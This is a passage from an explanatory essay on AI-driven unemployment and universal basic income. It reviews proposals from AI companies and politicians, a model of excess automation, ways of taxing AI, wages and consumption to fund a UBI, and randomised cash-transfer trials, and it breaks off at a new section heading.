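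Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, ties its measures to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the company favours wage insurance, training, retention incentives and wider access to investment accounts. At 10%, it gives priority to expanding unemployment insurance. Basic income appears only at unprecedented levels of unemployment, along with public investment funds and other ways of sharing ownership. The American rate is 4%, so unemployment would have to rise far higher before this plan called for a UBI.

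Grading the response by severity is sensible, but the unemployment rate doesn't count graduates who give up looking for work. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and wants governments to watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income too.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved away from cash payments. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he proposed taxing companies and land to distribute some of the wealth AI would create. He later suggested a "universal basic compute", under which everyone would own a slice of an AI model's computing capacity and could use it, sell it or give it away (Business Insider, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*). In an interview on April 30, 2026, he said he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had (Asia Business Daily, *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*). He now prefers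 "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities" (quoted in Weeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*).

Someone who has lost a job can't pay rent with computing power and would have to sell it, which would turn it into a cash payment of uncertain size. A fixed amount of computing power would also lose value as chips improve. A fixed share of all computing power would be more useful, and it could be worth a great deal if Restrepo is right that nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers.

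Elon Musk wrote in a post that a "universal high income", paid by checks from the federal government, is the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI (quoted in Rajan 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*). The post gives no amount or source of funds, so there is little in it to assess.

Some politicians want to tax AI but disagree about how to spend the money. Yang, in *Tax the Bots*, would use part of it for a UBI, which was also the main promise of his 2020 presidential campaign. Texas congressman Greg Casar would spend it on creating jobs, because he thinks most Americans want to work. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-off 50% tax on the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026).

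The AI companies have a financial interest in this debate. OpenAI offered the American government 5% of its shares, which Gooya News, reprinting a Euronews report, describes as an attempt to ease political pressure in Washington. A government that owns part of an AI company also profits when the company does, which may make it less willing to regulate strictly. Under Altman's compute proposal, the public would rely on a product that OpenAI sells. A warning that AI will replace half the workforce is also a claim about how valuable AI is, which matters to a company about to sell shares. Goldman (2026) reports that critics saw OpenAI's policy paper, with its proposals on taxes and working hours, as a cover for avoiding regulation.

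This is a reason to look for arguments that don't depend on the AI companies' forecasts, but it doesn't make the proposals wrong. Amodei's suggestion of higher taxes on AI companies would cost his own company money.

### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms may automate more than is good even for their owners. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but workers are also customers, so the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the market.

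In their model, N identical firms each decide what share α of their jobs to automate. Automating a job saves s, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also reduces the whole sector's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the sector's products, and η is the share of lost income that displaced workers recover from new jobs or transfers. Sales are split evenly, so the firm that automates the job bears only ℓ/N of this loss. Some jobs are harder to automate than others, and the cost of integrating the next one is kα, which rises as the firm automates more.

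A firm keeps automating until the cost of the next job equals its own gain, which gives α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and choose α = (s − ℓ)/k. The difference is the excess automation:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

Suppose that N = 5, s = 3, ℓ = 2 and k = 10, with one unit of money equal to $12,000. These numbers fit the example of the clerk, who earns $60,000 and whose job AI can do for $24,000, saving $36,000. If workers spend half their income in the sector and replace a fifth of the income they lose, each automated job reduces the sector's sales by $24,000. The employer loses only $4,800 of those sales, so it gains $31,200 per job before integration costs and automates 26% of its jobs. If the five firms decided together, they would automate only 10%.

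The next table shows how a firm's profit changes, per original job, compared with a sector where nobody automates.

| | The other four automate 10% | The other four automate 26% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 10% | +$600 | −$2,472 |
| This firm automates 26% | +$2,136 | −$936 |

A firm earns $1,536 more by choosing 26%, whatever the others do. So all five choose it, and each ends up $936 worse off than if none had used AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise of restraint would not help because every firm would profit from breaking it.

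Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the harm it does to other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In this example, the tax is 1.6 units, or $19,200. It cuts a firm's gain from automating a job from $31,200 to $12,000, and the firm stops automating at 10%.

A UBI doesn't change the decision. If everyone receives the same payment and spends part of it, each firm sells more and every number in the table rises by the same amount, so the advantage of automating 26% is still $1,536. The clerk gets $12,000 both before and after the layoff, so the layoff removes as much income as it would without a UBI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that higher sales may attract new firms to the market, which would make the problem slightly worse because each firm would bear a smaller share of the damage.

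Wage insurance does reduce excess automation, because only displaced workers receive it. If every displaced worker finds a job at two thirds of the old wage, excess automation in this example is 6.7% of jobs. Wage insurance that covers half of the pay cut lowers it to 3.3%.

Retention incentives of the kind Amodei proposes also directly affect a firm's decision to automate. A subsidy of $19,200 for each job a firm keeps would have the same effect as the tax, because a firm loses $19,200 either way when it automates a job. But the government would pay for the 90% of jobs that remain, most of which were never at risk. This comes to $17,280 per original job, while the tax raises $1,920.

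The model is simple, with one sector, one period and identical firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think these simplifications mostly lead it to understate the problem, because layoffs in one sector also reduce spending in others. They acknowledge that too few jobs have been lost so far for the effect to be visible, and that it may stay too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough. If the new jobs pay better than the old ones, firms automate too little instead of too much. They also warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

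Other assumptions may exaggerate the problem. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax this assumption, and with the numbers above, owners would have to spend two thirds of their profits there to remove the excess. That is a large share, but the real economy has other sources of demand, including AI companies' enormous investments in data centres. Central banks can also cut interest rates when spending is weak. The model is better read as a warning about rapid mass layoffs than as a description of 2026. Falling profits alongside such layoffs would be a sign that the warning had come true.

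### Santens's reply

Scott Santens, a longtime UBI campaigner, replied in Forward Future that the paper's conclusion about UBI is built into its assumptions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a UBI as a constant, and a constant cannot affect a decision at the margin. They acknowledge that their results "should not be read as a verdict on all UBI designs". Santens thinks this caveat should have been the headline.

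His main argument is that a UBI would also raise η, the share of lost income that people recover. With $1,000 a month, the clerk could finish a course and wait for a $55,000 job instead of taking the first one at $40,000. This is possible, but someone who can afford to wait may also stay out of work longer, which lowers η in the meantime. The cash trials provide some evidence on which effect is larger.

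Santens also expects people with a secure income to spend more on live music, handmade goods and other things that people make, which would create jobs that a one-sector model leaves out. These jobs resemble Korinek and Suh's nostalgic jobs. Santens does not estimate how many there would be.

In the Forward Future article, Santens argues that a country can have both a UBI and an automation tax, since the tax could pay for the UBI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree that the two are complements, but they want the tax to slow automation, while Santens wants automation to go as fast as it safely can. In the example, the tax raises $1,920 per original job, about a sixth of what a $12,000 UBI for each worker would cost. No other rate raises much more, because a higher tax leaves fewer automated jobs to tax, so a country that wanted a large UBI would need to tax something else as well.

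Santens would like the dividend to rise with automation. He could make more of this reply, because a payment linked to profits is no longer a constant. It resembles a policy that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas analyse separately, in which workers receive a share of their firms' profits. Under that policy, when automation reduces profits across the sector, workers have less to spend, so each firm loses a little more from its own layoffs and automates slightly less. With the numbers above, giving workers all of the profits would reduce automation only from 26% to about 23%, still far above 10%.

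### Jobs, training and shares

A job guarantee would help the clerk who finds no work more than a UBI would. A guaranteed job paying $30,000 a year would replace half the lost wage, and the government would get work in return. The guarantee would help the graduate just as much. It would not help someone too ill to work, or the clerk who already has a $40,000 job.

The difficulty is finding enough useful work. During the 1930s, two federal programs each employed about 3 million Americans out of a labour force of about 50 million, but Dynan and colleagues doubt that public works could do this again, since construction now depends much more on skilled labour and machinery. They think the care of children and old people is more promising. It needs little equipment, some of it needs little training, and many families will want more of it than they can afford. They expect machines to take over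 only part of this work. But people who take the job only because nothing else is available may not be good at it, and a bad caregiver can do real harm.

Job guarantees have somewhat more public support than universal payments. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, Ramamurti asked how people should get an income if robots and AI did almost all paid work. Of the respondents, 39% chose a guaranteed public job, 31% chose a universal monthly payment, and 24% were unsure. The survey also found that 67% thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad because people need work for purpose and dignity. An experiment in a refugee camp suggests they may be right: employment improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did, and two thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. But a refugee camp offers few other ways to spend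 the day, so the result may not apply to people with money and freedom of movement.

Successful retraining is the best outcome for the clerk. A course that leads to a $50,000 job instead of a $40,000 one is worth as much to the clerk as wage insurance for half the gap, and nobody has to keep paying for it. Retraining programs have a mixed record. Those that succeed tend to select applicants carefully and prepare them for particular occupations in which local employers are short of staff. Hyman found that training and other support under Trade Adjustment Assistance raised earnings, but that the gain faded within ten years, perhaps because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. The gain may fade sooner if AI changes those skills faster, and retraining cannot help at all once AI can do the new job too.

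Universal basic capital would give everyone shares or another stake in productive assets. Growiec and colleagues think the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are universal basic capital and a UBI that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. They reason that if nearly all income ends up going to the owners of computers and robots, only a policy that redistributes this income can keep pace. A fixed $12,000 payment would fall further behind capital income over time.

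Giving people shares in companies has some advantages over a tax-funded payment. Dynan and colleagues point out that a new Congress can lower a tax rate with a narrow majority, but would find it harder to take back shares that people already own. Companies can also avoid taxes much more easily than they can avoid paying their shareholders. But people may sell their shares too early or invest badly. If the government holds the shares in a fund instead, politicians may be tempted to use it to favour particular companies.

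The main problem is that the proposed stakes are too small. To pay $12,000 a year at a 4% return, each person would need $300,000 of capital. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, or about $125 for each American, which would yield $5 a year. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) cites a valuation for Anthropic of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, at which the fund would add between $220 and $290 per person. Such funds could grow quickly if AI companies do, but these two together would have to be more than 700 times larger to pay each person $12,000 a year.

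A stake of $300,000 would share a UBI's weakness as compensation, because the clerk and the colleague would each get one. The accounts that Anthropic proposes partly avoid this. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* explains that children, young adults and workers in exposed jobs could withdraw money during career transitions. The clerk could draw on the account after losing the job, while the colleague left theirs invested. This would combine a dividend for everyone with some insurance for the people who need it, but only once the accounts had had time to grow, so a graduate looking for a first job in 2026 would find very little in one.

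## How would a basic income be paid for, and how large could it be?

A UBI of $12,000 a year for every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion, or a tenth of national output. Broad taxes on income or spending could pay for it, if voters accepted them. Taxes on AI companies alone would fall far short today. Automation makes the choice of tax more important, because it shrinks the wages that governments now rely on for most of their revenue.

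### The bill for $12,000 a year

Paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would have a gross cost of $3.24 trillion a year. Revenue projections in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), imply a GDP of about $32 trillion, so the UBI would cost about 10% of GDP. It would also equal 60% of federal revenue, which was $5.4 trillion in fiscal year 2026 according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US fiscal 2026 deficit hit $2 trillion as spending topped $7.4 trillion* (2026).

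The U.S. government has no surplus to put toward a basic income. It ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, the largest in five years (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, 2026).

Suppose Congress funds the UBI with a flat tax on personal income, on top of existing taxes. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) estimates that such a tax could reach personal income equal to roughly 80% of GDP. That income is now about $25.6 trillion, so the rate would have to be 12.7%. People with an income of about $95,000 would break even, paying as much in the new tax as they receive in UBI. The table divides adults into five groups of 54 million, with made-up income shares that are roughly like America's.

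| Group | Share of all income | Average income | New tax | Gain or loss after the $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 3% | $14,200 | $1,800 | +$10,200 |
| Second fifth | 8% | $37,900 | $4,800 | +$7,200 |
| Middle fifth | 14% | $66,400 | $8,400 | +$3,600 |
| Fourth fifth | 21% | $99,600 | $12,600 | −$600 |
| Richest fifth | 54% | $256,000 | $32,400 | −$20,400 |

The net cost, which the top two groups pay to the other three, is about $1.13 trillion. This is 3.5% of GDP and roughly a third of the gross cost.

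Each $1,000 a year of basic income adds $270 billion to the annual cost and about one percentage point to the income tax needed to pay for it, so $500 a month needs a tax of 6.3% and $2,000 a month needs 25%. At $12,000 a year, total American taxes at all levels of government would rise from about 25% of GDP to 35%. That is close to the average for rich countries, but most of them spend the money on pensions and public services.

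### A payment with no tax behind it

Growiec and colleagues find that a UBI does not reduce inequality unless a tax funds it. They measure inequality mainly by the variance of incomes, which depends on the differences between them. If one person has an income of $20,000 and another has $100,000, giving each $12,000 leaves the difference at $80,000. Their theoretical model of an economy with machines, human thinking and AI doesn't specify people's preferences or the structure of markets, so it can show the direction of an effect but not its size.

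This result depends heavily on the measure. The richer person starts with five times as much as the poorer one and ends with three and a half times as much, which lowers the pair's Gini coefficient from 0.33 to 0.28. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that the Gini would change slightly.

The more practical objection is that cash doesn't produce goods. If the government borrowed the whole $3.24 trillion, the deficit would exceed $5 trillion, or 16% of GDP. Some of the extra spending might put idle workers and factories to use, but once none were idle, prices would rise.

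### Why automation weakens the tax base

Taxes that employers and other payers withhold, mostly from wages, made up two thirds of federal revenue in the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year ($2.23 trillion of $3.32 trillion), according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Corporate income tax was expected to bring in only 7% of the year's revenue. Corporate tax receipts fell by 24% in the first nine months, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

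When income moves from wages to profits, the government can lose tax revenue. Wossnig notes that in rich countries, taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone, which would be $20,000 for the bank clerk who earned $60,000. If the bank replaces the clerk with AI that costs $24,000, its profit rises by $36,000, and the 21% federal corporate tax on that is $7,560. The government may also collect tax from the bank's shareholders and from the AI company, if that company makes a profit. But it has lost most of the tax on the clerk's job just as the clerk starts to need support.

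Raising the tax on the remaining wages works only up to a point. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

L / (1 + εL)

where L is the labour share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. The tax rate that raises this maximum is 1 / (1 + εL). The table assumes ε = 0.5, so that a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 5%.

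| Labour share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

On these assumptions, labour taxes alone could not fund both current government spending and a $12,000 UBI if the labour share fell below about 42%. If it fell to 10%, they could not fund even the UBI.

Economic growth would make a fixed payment easier to fund. If AI doubled GDP, paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost 5% of GDP instead of 10%. But people who had lost their wages would probably not be satisfied with the same $12,000 in an economy twice as rich.

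### Taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood think a consumption tax should become the main source of revenue as labour's role declines. Most rich countries already have one, called a value-added tax. A bakery adds the tax to the price of bread and reclaims the tax it paid on flour, ovens and software, so only the final customer bears it.

People pay a consumption tax whatever the source of their money. If the rate is 25%, an heir who spends $1 million gets $800,000 worth of goods and pays $200,000 in tax. The effect is the same as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. In general, a consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to a tax of t / (1 + t) on both. A consumption tax also doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or in ten years.

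Consumption is about two thirds of GDP, so a consumption tax of about 15% would pay for the UBI. If shops passed the whole tax on, $12,000 would buy what $10,400 buys today, and a government that wanted to protect recipients' purchasing power would have to pay them more. A rate of about 53% would fund the UBI and replace every existing American tax.

People avoid consumption taxes by buying abroad, paying cash without a receipt or doing things for themselves, such as washing up by hand instead of buying a taxed dishwasher. Avoidance gets worse at high rates. Rich people also save a larger share of their income, and Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than a tax aimed at capital.

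A consumption tax also depends on capital owners eventually spending their money. Korinek and Lockwood describe a later stage in which AI systems, or a few people who already have everything they want, reinvest nearly all the proceeds. The government would then have to tax AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now means less growth later. In their simplest version, the best tax is about 4% of the capital a year, which matches a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future.

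### Taxing capital income and AI rent

A tax on capital income may discourage investment. Suppose investors will build a $1 billion data centre only if they receive at least 5% a year, or $50 million. If the centre earns exactly that, a 30% tax leaves them $35 million, so they may not build it. In Korinek and Lockwood's basic model, replacing a capital income tax with a consumption tax could make everyone better off. The model assumes that people can borrow freely and that their earning ability never changes, assumptions that are far from true of a worker whom AI has just displaced. Korinek and Lockwood accept capital income taxes as a second-best option when wealth is very unequal and the consumption tax cannot practically be raised further.

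Capital receives about a third of American output, so the UBI would need an extra tax of about 30% on all capital income. If automation raised capital's share to 80%, a rate of 13% would be enough. A major advantage of taxing capital is that the base grows as wages shrink. But capital is easier to move abroad than workers are, and owners can postpone capital gains tax by not selling their shares. A company that borrows to buy equipment can sometimes deduct so much interest and depreciation that its effective tax rate on the investment is negative.

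AI rent is a better target for a tax. If the data centre earns $150 million instead of $50 million, the extra $100 million is rent. An 80% tax on that rent would leave investors $70 million, so they would still build it.

A cash-flow tax can separate rent from the normal return. The company deducts the whole investment at once but can't deduct interest. At a rate of 30%, a $100 investment reduces the company's tax bill by $30, so its owners put in $70. If the investment returns $105 a year later, the company pays $31.50 in tax and the owners keep $73.50, which is still a 5% return. The government also earns 5% on its $30. If the investment returns $150, the government gets $45. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. A cash-flow tax comes close to literal co-ownership, since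 in this example the government puts in 30% of the investment and gets 30% of what it returns.

But a co-owner also shares losses. For the tax to be neutral, the government would have to send money to companies whose investments fail, and voters may object. It is also hard to tell rent from a reward for risk. If one AI company in ten succeeds, its profit may only make up for what investors lost on the other nine.

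AI rent may also be small. Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies have so far run at a loss, and that free models from competitors could push prices down until little rent remains. Customers would benefit, but the government would have little to tax. Land and natural resources are a more dependable tax base, since nobody can move them. However, they account for less than 5% of income, so even a 100% tax would pay for less than half of the UBI.

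### Taxing AI use

AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Wossnig lists several proposals to tax this use. For example, the investor Mark Cuban has suggested a federal charge per token, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo a 10% surcharge, and Dario Amodei a 3% levy on revenue.

These taxes are easy to understand, but they would raise too little to fund a UBI. A 3% levy would raise $3.24 trillion only if AI companies earned $108 trillion a year, more than three times American GDP. Even the 10% surcharge would raise that much only if AI sales were as large as the whole economy. These taxes could pay for retraining or wage insurance.

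A fixed charge per token would also become larger relative to the price, because token prices keep falling, by roughly two-hundred-fold a year according to one critic, Dave Friedman. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10 and 2,000% to a price of five cents. AI companies also decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. Customers could avoid the charge by running a free model on their own computers or buying from a foreign company.

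Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers buy them and exempt businesses, as a value-added tax does. A person who pays for a chatbot would owe the tax, but a hospital that uses AI to read scans would not. The exemption avoids making useful investment more expensive, but it also covers employers who replace workers with AI, whom Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to tax.

Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to become less important over time. They assume that software will become abundant while the chips and robots that run it remain scarce, so most of the income will go to the owners of hardware. A tax on chips or robots would last longer, but it discourages investment. They also discuss a proposal by Larsen and colleagues to cap the number of chips and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find this charge harder to avoid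 because they would have to pay before building.

### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund owns shares and other assets and pays part of the return to the government or directly to citizens. Norway built its fund from oil revenue. Singapore's government may spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its reserves.

A government fund that owns shares and pays out the dividends handles uncertainty about AI better than a fixed payment does. If AI achieves less than expected, the dividends stay small, but so does the need for them. If AI takes over most work, the shares should rise in value at about the time revenue from wage taxes collapses. Buying the shares at the market price also avoids discouraging investment.

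But the government would first have to build up the fund. At a return of 4%, the fund would need $81 trillion, about two and a half times GDP, to pay every adult $12,000 a year. If the government saved 1% of GDP, or $320 billion, each year and reinvested the returns, the fund could pay each adult about $570 a year after ten years.

Taking shares from AI companies would be faster. Most Americans polled in July 2026 thought that AI companies should give half their stock to a public fund (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). Investors would fear a second seizure, although in theory a completely unexpected one does no harm to investment, because the investment has already been made. Companies might also put their most valuable new work into a separate firm in which the fund had no shares. The British MP Liam Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*,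 proposes that the public get its stake by investing instead, through a national fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth.

### How much AI income would be enough?

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi calculates how capable AI would have to become for its profits to fund a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult. Those payments would total 11% of 2024 GDP. Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks, that no new kinds of work appear, and that 60% of AI income goes to computing, safety and other costs. The government is assumed to get 14.5% of the rest, about the share of company profits that federal corporate tax takes.

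Nayebi concludes that AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive at those tasks as the automation that preceded it. If the government took a third of the income after costs, 3.2 times would be enough. Nayebi's main point is that governments can greatly reduce how productive AI needs to be by claiming a larger share.

The 5.6 figure, however, would require AI income to exceed GDP, which is impossible. If 40% of AI income remains after costs and the government takes 14.5% of that, it receives 5.8% of AI income. Even if AI income made up the entire GDP, the government would collect only 5.8% of GDP, about half of what it needs. The table shows how large AI income would have to be in each of Nayebi's cases.

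| Payment | Government's share after costs | Nayebi's productivity threshold | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of GDP | 14.5% | 5.6 times | 190%, which is impossible |
| 11% of GDP | 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 5% of GDP | 14.5% | 3.3 times | 86% |
| 5% of GDP | 33% | 1.9 times | 38% |

At current tax rates, then, AI profits could not fund this UBI however much AI improved, unless the costs also fell. With a one-third share, AI profits could fund it, but only once AI had taken over most production. A smaller payment, or one partly funded by other taxes, would be possible much sooner.

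### Countries that import AI

The problem is harder for countries whose AI comes from abroad. If a British insurer replaces its clerks with an American company's AI, it pays a fee to that company's American or Irish office. The fee is a business expense, so the insurer deducts it from its taxable profit. Britain loses the tax on the clerks' wages and has to support the clerks, while another country can tax the AI company.

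Wossnig simulates such an economy with 2,000 households, a firm, a government and a foreign AI owner. The owner charges rent equal to a quarter of the value that AI and office workers produce, or about 13% of national output. Wossnig chose this level of rent as a plausible illustration, not an estimate. The next table gives the long-run results.

| Policy | Revenue from the taxes on business and AI, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners own |
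|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate tax only | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

Corporate tax raises almost nothing because the profit leaves the country as a deductible fee. The robot tax raises some money, but in this model most of the rent comes from software. Foreign ownership grows because the AI company uses its profits to buy shares in the country. This result depends on that choice. If the company instead spent all its profits on the country's goods, it would end up owning none of the capital.

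Wossnig concludes that a country can afford to support displaced workers only if it taxes the AI rent. In the simulation behind this conclusion, unemployed people receive half their former wage rather than a UBI. The simulation also supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because public finances end up weak but not bankrupt with income tax alone. In a different simulation, a government that pays a universal income goes hopelessly into debt with a 15% income tax but stays solvent with a 30% one, so the amount of tax matters as well as what is taxed. Even together, the robot tax and AI levy raise only 5.2% of output, about half of what a UBI costing 10% of output would need.

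AI companies could also avoid part of the levy by booking some of their British revenue in a low-tax country. Moving their servers abroad would not help, because the levy applies to what they earn from British customers. When Wossnig allows for this shifting of revenue, the amount raised by a wider set of taxes falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. Tax treaties often cap charges on cross-border fees, and the United States has objected to existing taxes on digital services, including Britain's 2% tax.

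Shared rules on where companies report profits would make tax avoidance harder, but poor countries would still have little AI industry to tax. Growiec and colleagues cite the argument that full automation would require a global UBI. Paying $1,000 a year to 8 billion people would cost $8 trillion, about a quarter of American GDP, and no institution has the power to collect it.

### Work incentives and existing benefits

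If a UBI led people to work less, as critics expect, taxable income would fall. The new tax could also discourage work, because people would keep less of any extra money they earned. If taxable income and existing tax revenue both fell by 5%, the new income tax would have to rise from 12.7% to about 15%, which might discourage work further.

Supporters reply that means-tested benefits can discourage work even more. Someone who loses 60 cents of benefits for every dollar earned has little reason to take a part-time job, whereas they would keep a UBI. That is a good reply for people on such benefits, but most workers don't receive them and would face a higher tax. The cash trials can show how people respond to the payment but not to the higher tax, because participants don't pay it.

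Korinek and Juelfs, whose work Korinek and Lockwood cite, consider whether governments should require people to work to receive payments once human labour has lost most of its value. They find that such a requirement makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social contact, political stability or a structure to the day.

The other common criticism is that a UBI might replace programs that give some people much more than it would. CBO expected Social Security, which pays retired and disabled people, to cost $1.67 trillion in 2026. Divided equally among all adults, that money would come to only about $6,200 each. A retired person with a $24,000 pension would lose nearly three quarters of it, and some of that money would go to people with good salaries. Cash is an even worse substitute for public health insurance, because a year of cancer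 treatment can cost far more than $12,000.

A government could avoid this by replacing only the part of each pension that overlaps with the UBI. The retired person would receive $12,000 as a UBI and $12,000 as a pension, for the same total of $24,000. With about 65 million adults on Social Security, this would save up to $780 billion a year and cut the new income tax from 12.7% to 9.6%. But those 65 million people would gain little or nothing from the UBI, and any who had other taxable income would still have to pay the new tax.

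## What do people do when they are given money without conditions?

Most people keep working. In trials in rich countries, people who received a regular payment worked about as much as before or cut back by an hour or two a week, and they spent most of the freed time on leisure and with other people. But these trials lasted only a few years, and nobody raised the recipients' taxes to pay for them, so they are better evidence of how people respond to a temporary gift than to a permanent UBI.

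All the schemes in the table except Alaska's are randomised trials. Researchers chose the recipients (in Kenya, whole villages) by lottery and compared them with a control group that received little or nothing.

| Scheme | Recipients | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Texas, 2020–23 | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 4.1 percentage points fewer in work; 1 to 2 hours a week less |
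| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No change in employment; perhaps 1.3 hours a week less |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years, replacing a benefit of equal size | Little or none |
| Stockton, California, from 2019 | 125 residents of poorer neighbourhoods | $500 a month for two years | Perhaps more full-time work |
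| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 195 villages | About $22 a month for 12 years or two, or a lump sum | No overall change; more self-employment |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Every resident | About $2,000 a year | No change in employment; more part-time work |

### Work and earnings

The best data come from a trial in Illinois and Texas run by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The payment raised the average household's income of about $29,900 by 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients' own income, excluding the payment, fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the control group. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar a household received, it brought in 28 cents less from other sources.

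Vivalt and colleagues trace most of the average drop of one to two hours of work a week to people who had no main job at all. Few recipients simply worked a slightly shorter week, so the average is misleading. If a job takes 40 hours a week, having 4.1 fewer people in work out of every 100 lowers the average by 1.6 hours, which is roughly the whole drop.

The $1,800 fall is about 5% of income, and a fall of that size would raise the tax needed for a $12,000 UBI from 12.7% to about 15%. The payment lengthened the average spell out of work only from 7.8 months to 8.6, so the Hoover Institution writer's fear that millions would never work goes well beyond this evidence. But a three-year trial can't show whether people would give up work for good.

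Santens hopes that a basic income would let displaced workers hold out for better jobs. Recipients in the trial did take longer to return to work, but their new jobs were no better. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. The clerk who waits for a $55,000 job instead of taking one at $40,000 gains about $7.50 an hour. A few recipients may have gained about that much, but not enough of them to raise the average noticeably.

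*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no change in employment among recipients in Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen. A campaign group that favours basic income paid for the trial, but the employment figures come from employers' reports to the social security system, so recipients could not misreport them. Because the trial had few recipients, the estimate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, which does not rule out a fall as large as the American one. Recipients also reported working 1.3 hours a week less than the 1,580 people in the control group, which is close to the American figure but could be due to chance.

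The Finnish government instead replaced recipients' unemployment benefit with the €560, so they were no richer at first, but they kept the money if they found a job. Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculate that this lowered the effective tax on taking a full-time job by 23 percentage points, yet it had "minor employment effects at best". In the first year, recipients worked about a day and a half more than the control group, which averaged 49 days. The gap was six days between November 2017 and October 2018, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). But the government tightened the rules for unemployment benefits in January 2018, which affected the two groups differently, so nobody can say how much of that gap the basic income caused.

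Finland removed much of the penalty that benefits place on working, and hardly anyone responded. This weakens the argument for a UBI as a way to free people from that penalty. However, *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* (Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos) reports that in another trial, a means-tested guaranteed income lowered participation in work by 22%. Adding a benefit that shrinks as people earn may reduce work more than removing an existing one increases it.

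The Stockton trial does not clearly show that cash helps people find work, although campaigners often cite it as evidence. After a year, 40% of recipients had full-time jobs, up from 28%. But full-time work also rose in the control group, from 32% to 37%, so at most seven points of the recipients' 12-point rise are due to the money. That is about nine people, too few to rule out chance.

Comparisons without a control group are therefore a poor guide. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 American pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment, but it combines randomised trials with weaker studies and participants' own accounts. A working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), reports an average rise in employment of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised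 pilots. Because this is a simple average, a pilot with 100 recipients counts as much as one with 1,000, so the Illinois and Texas trial is better evidence of the effect of $1,000 a month.

### When the whole community is paid

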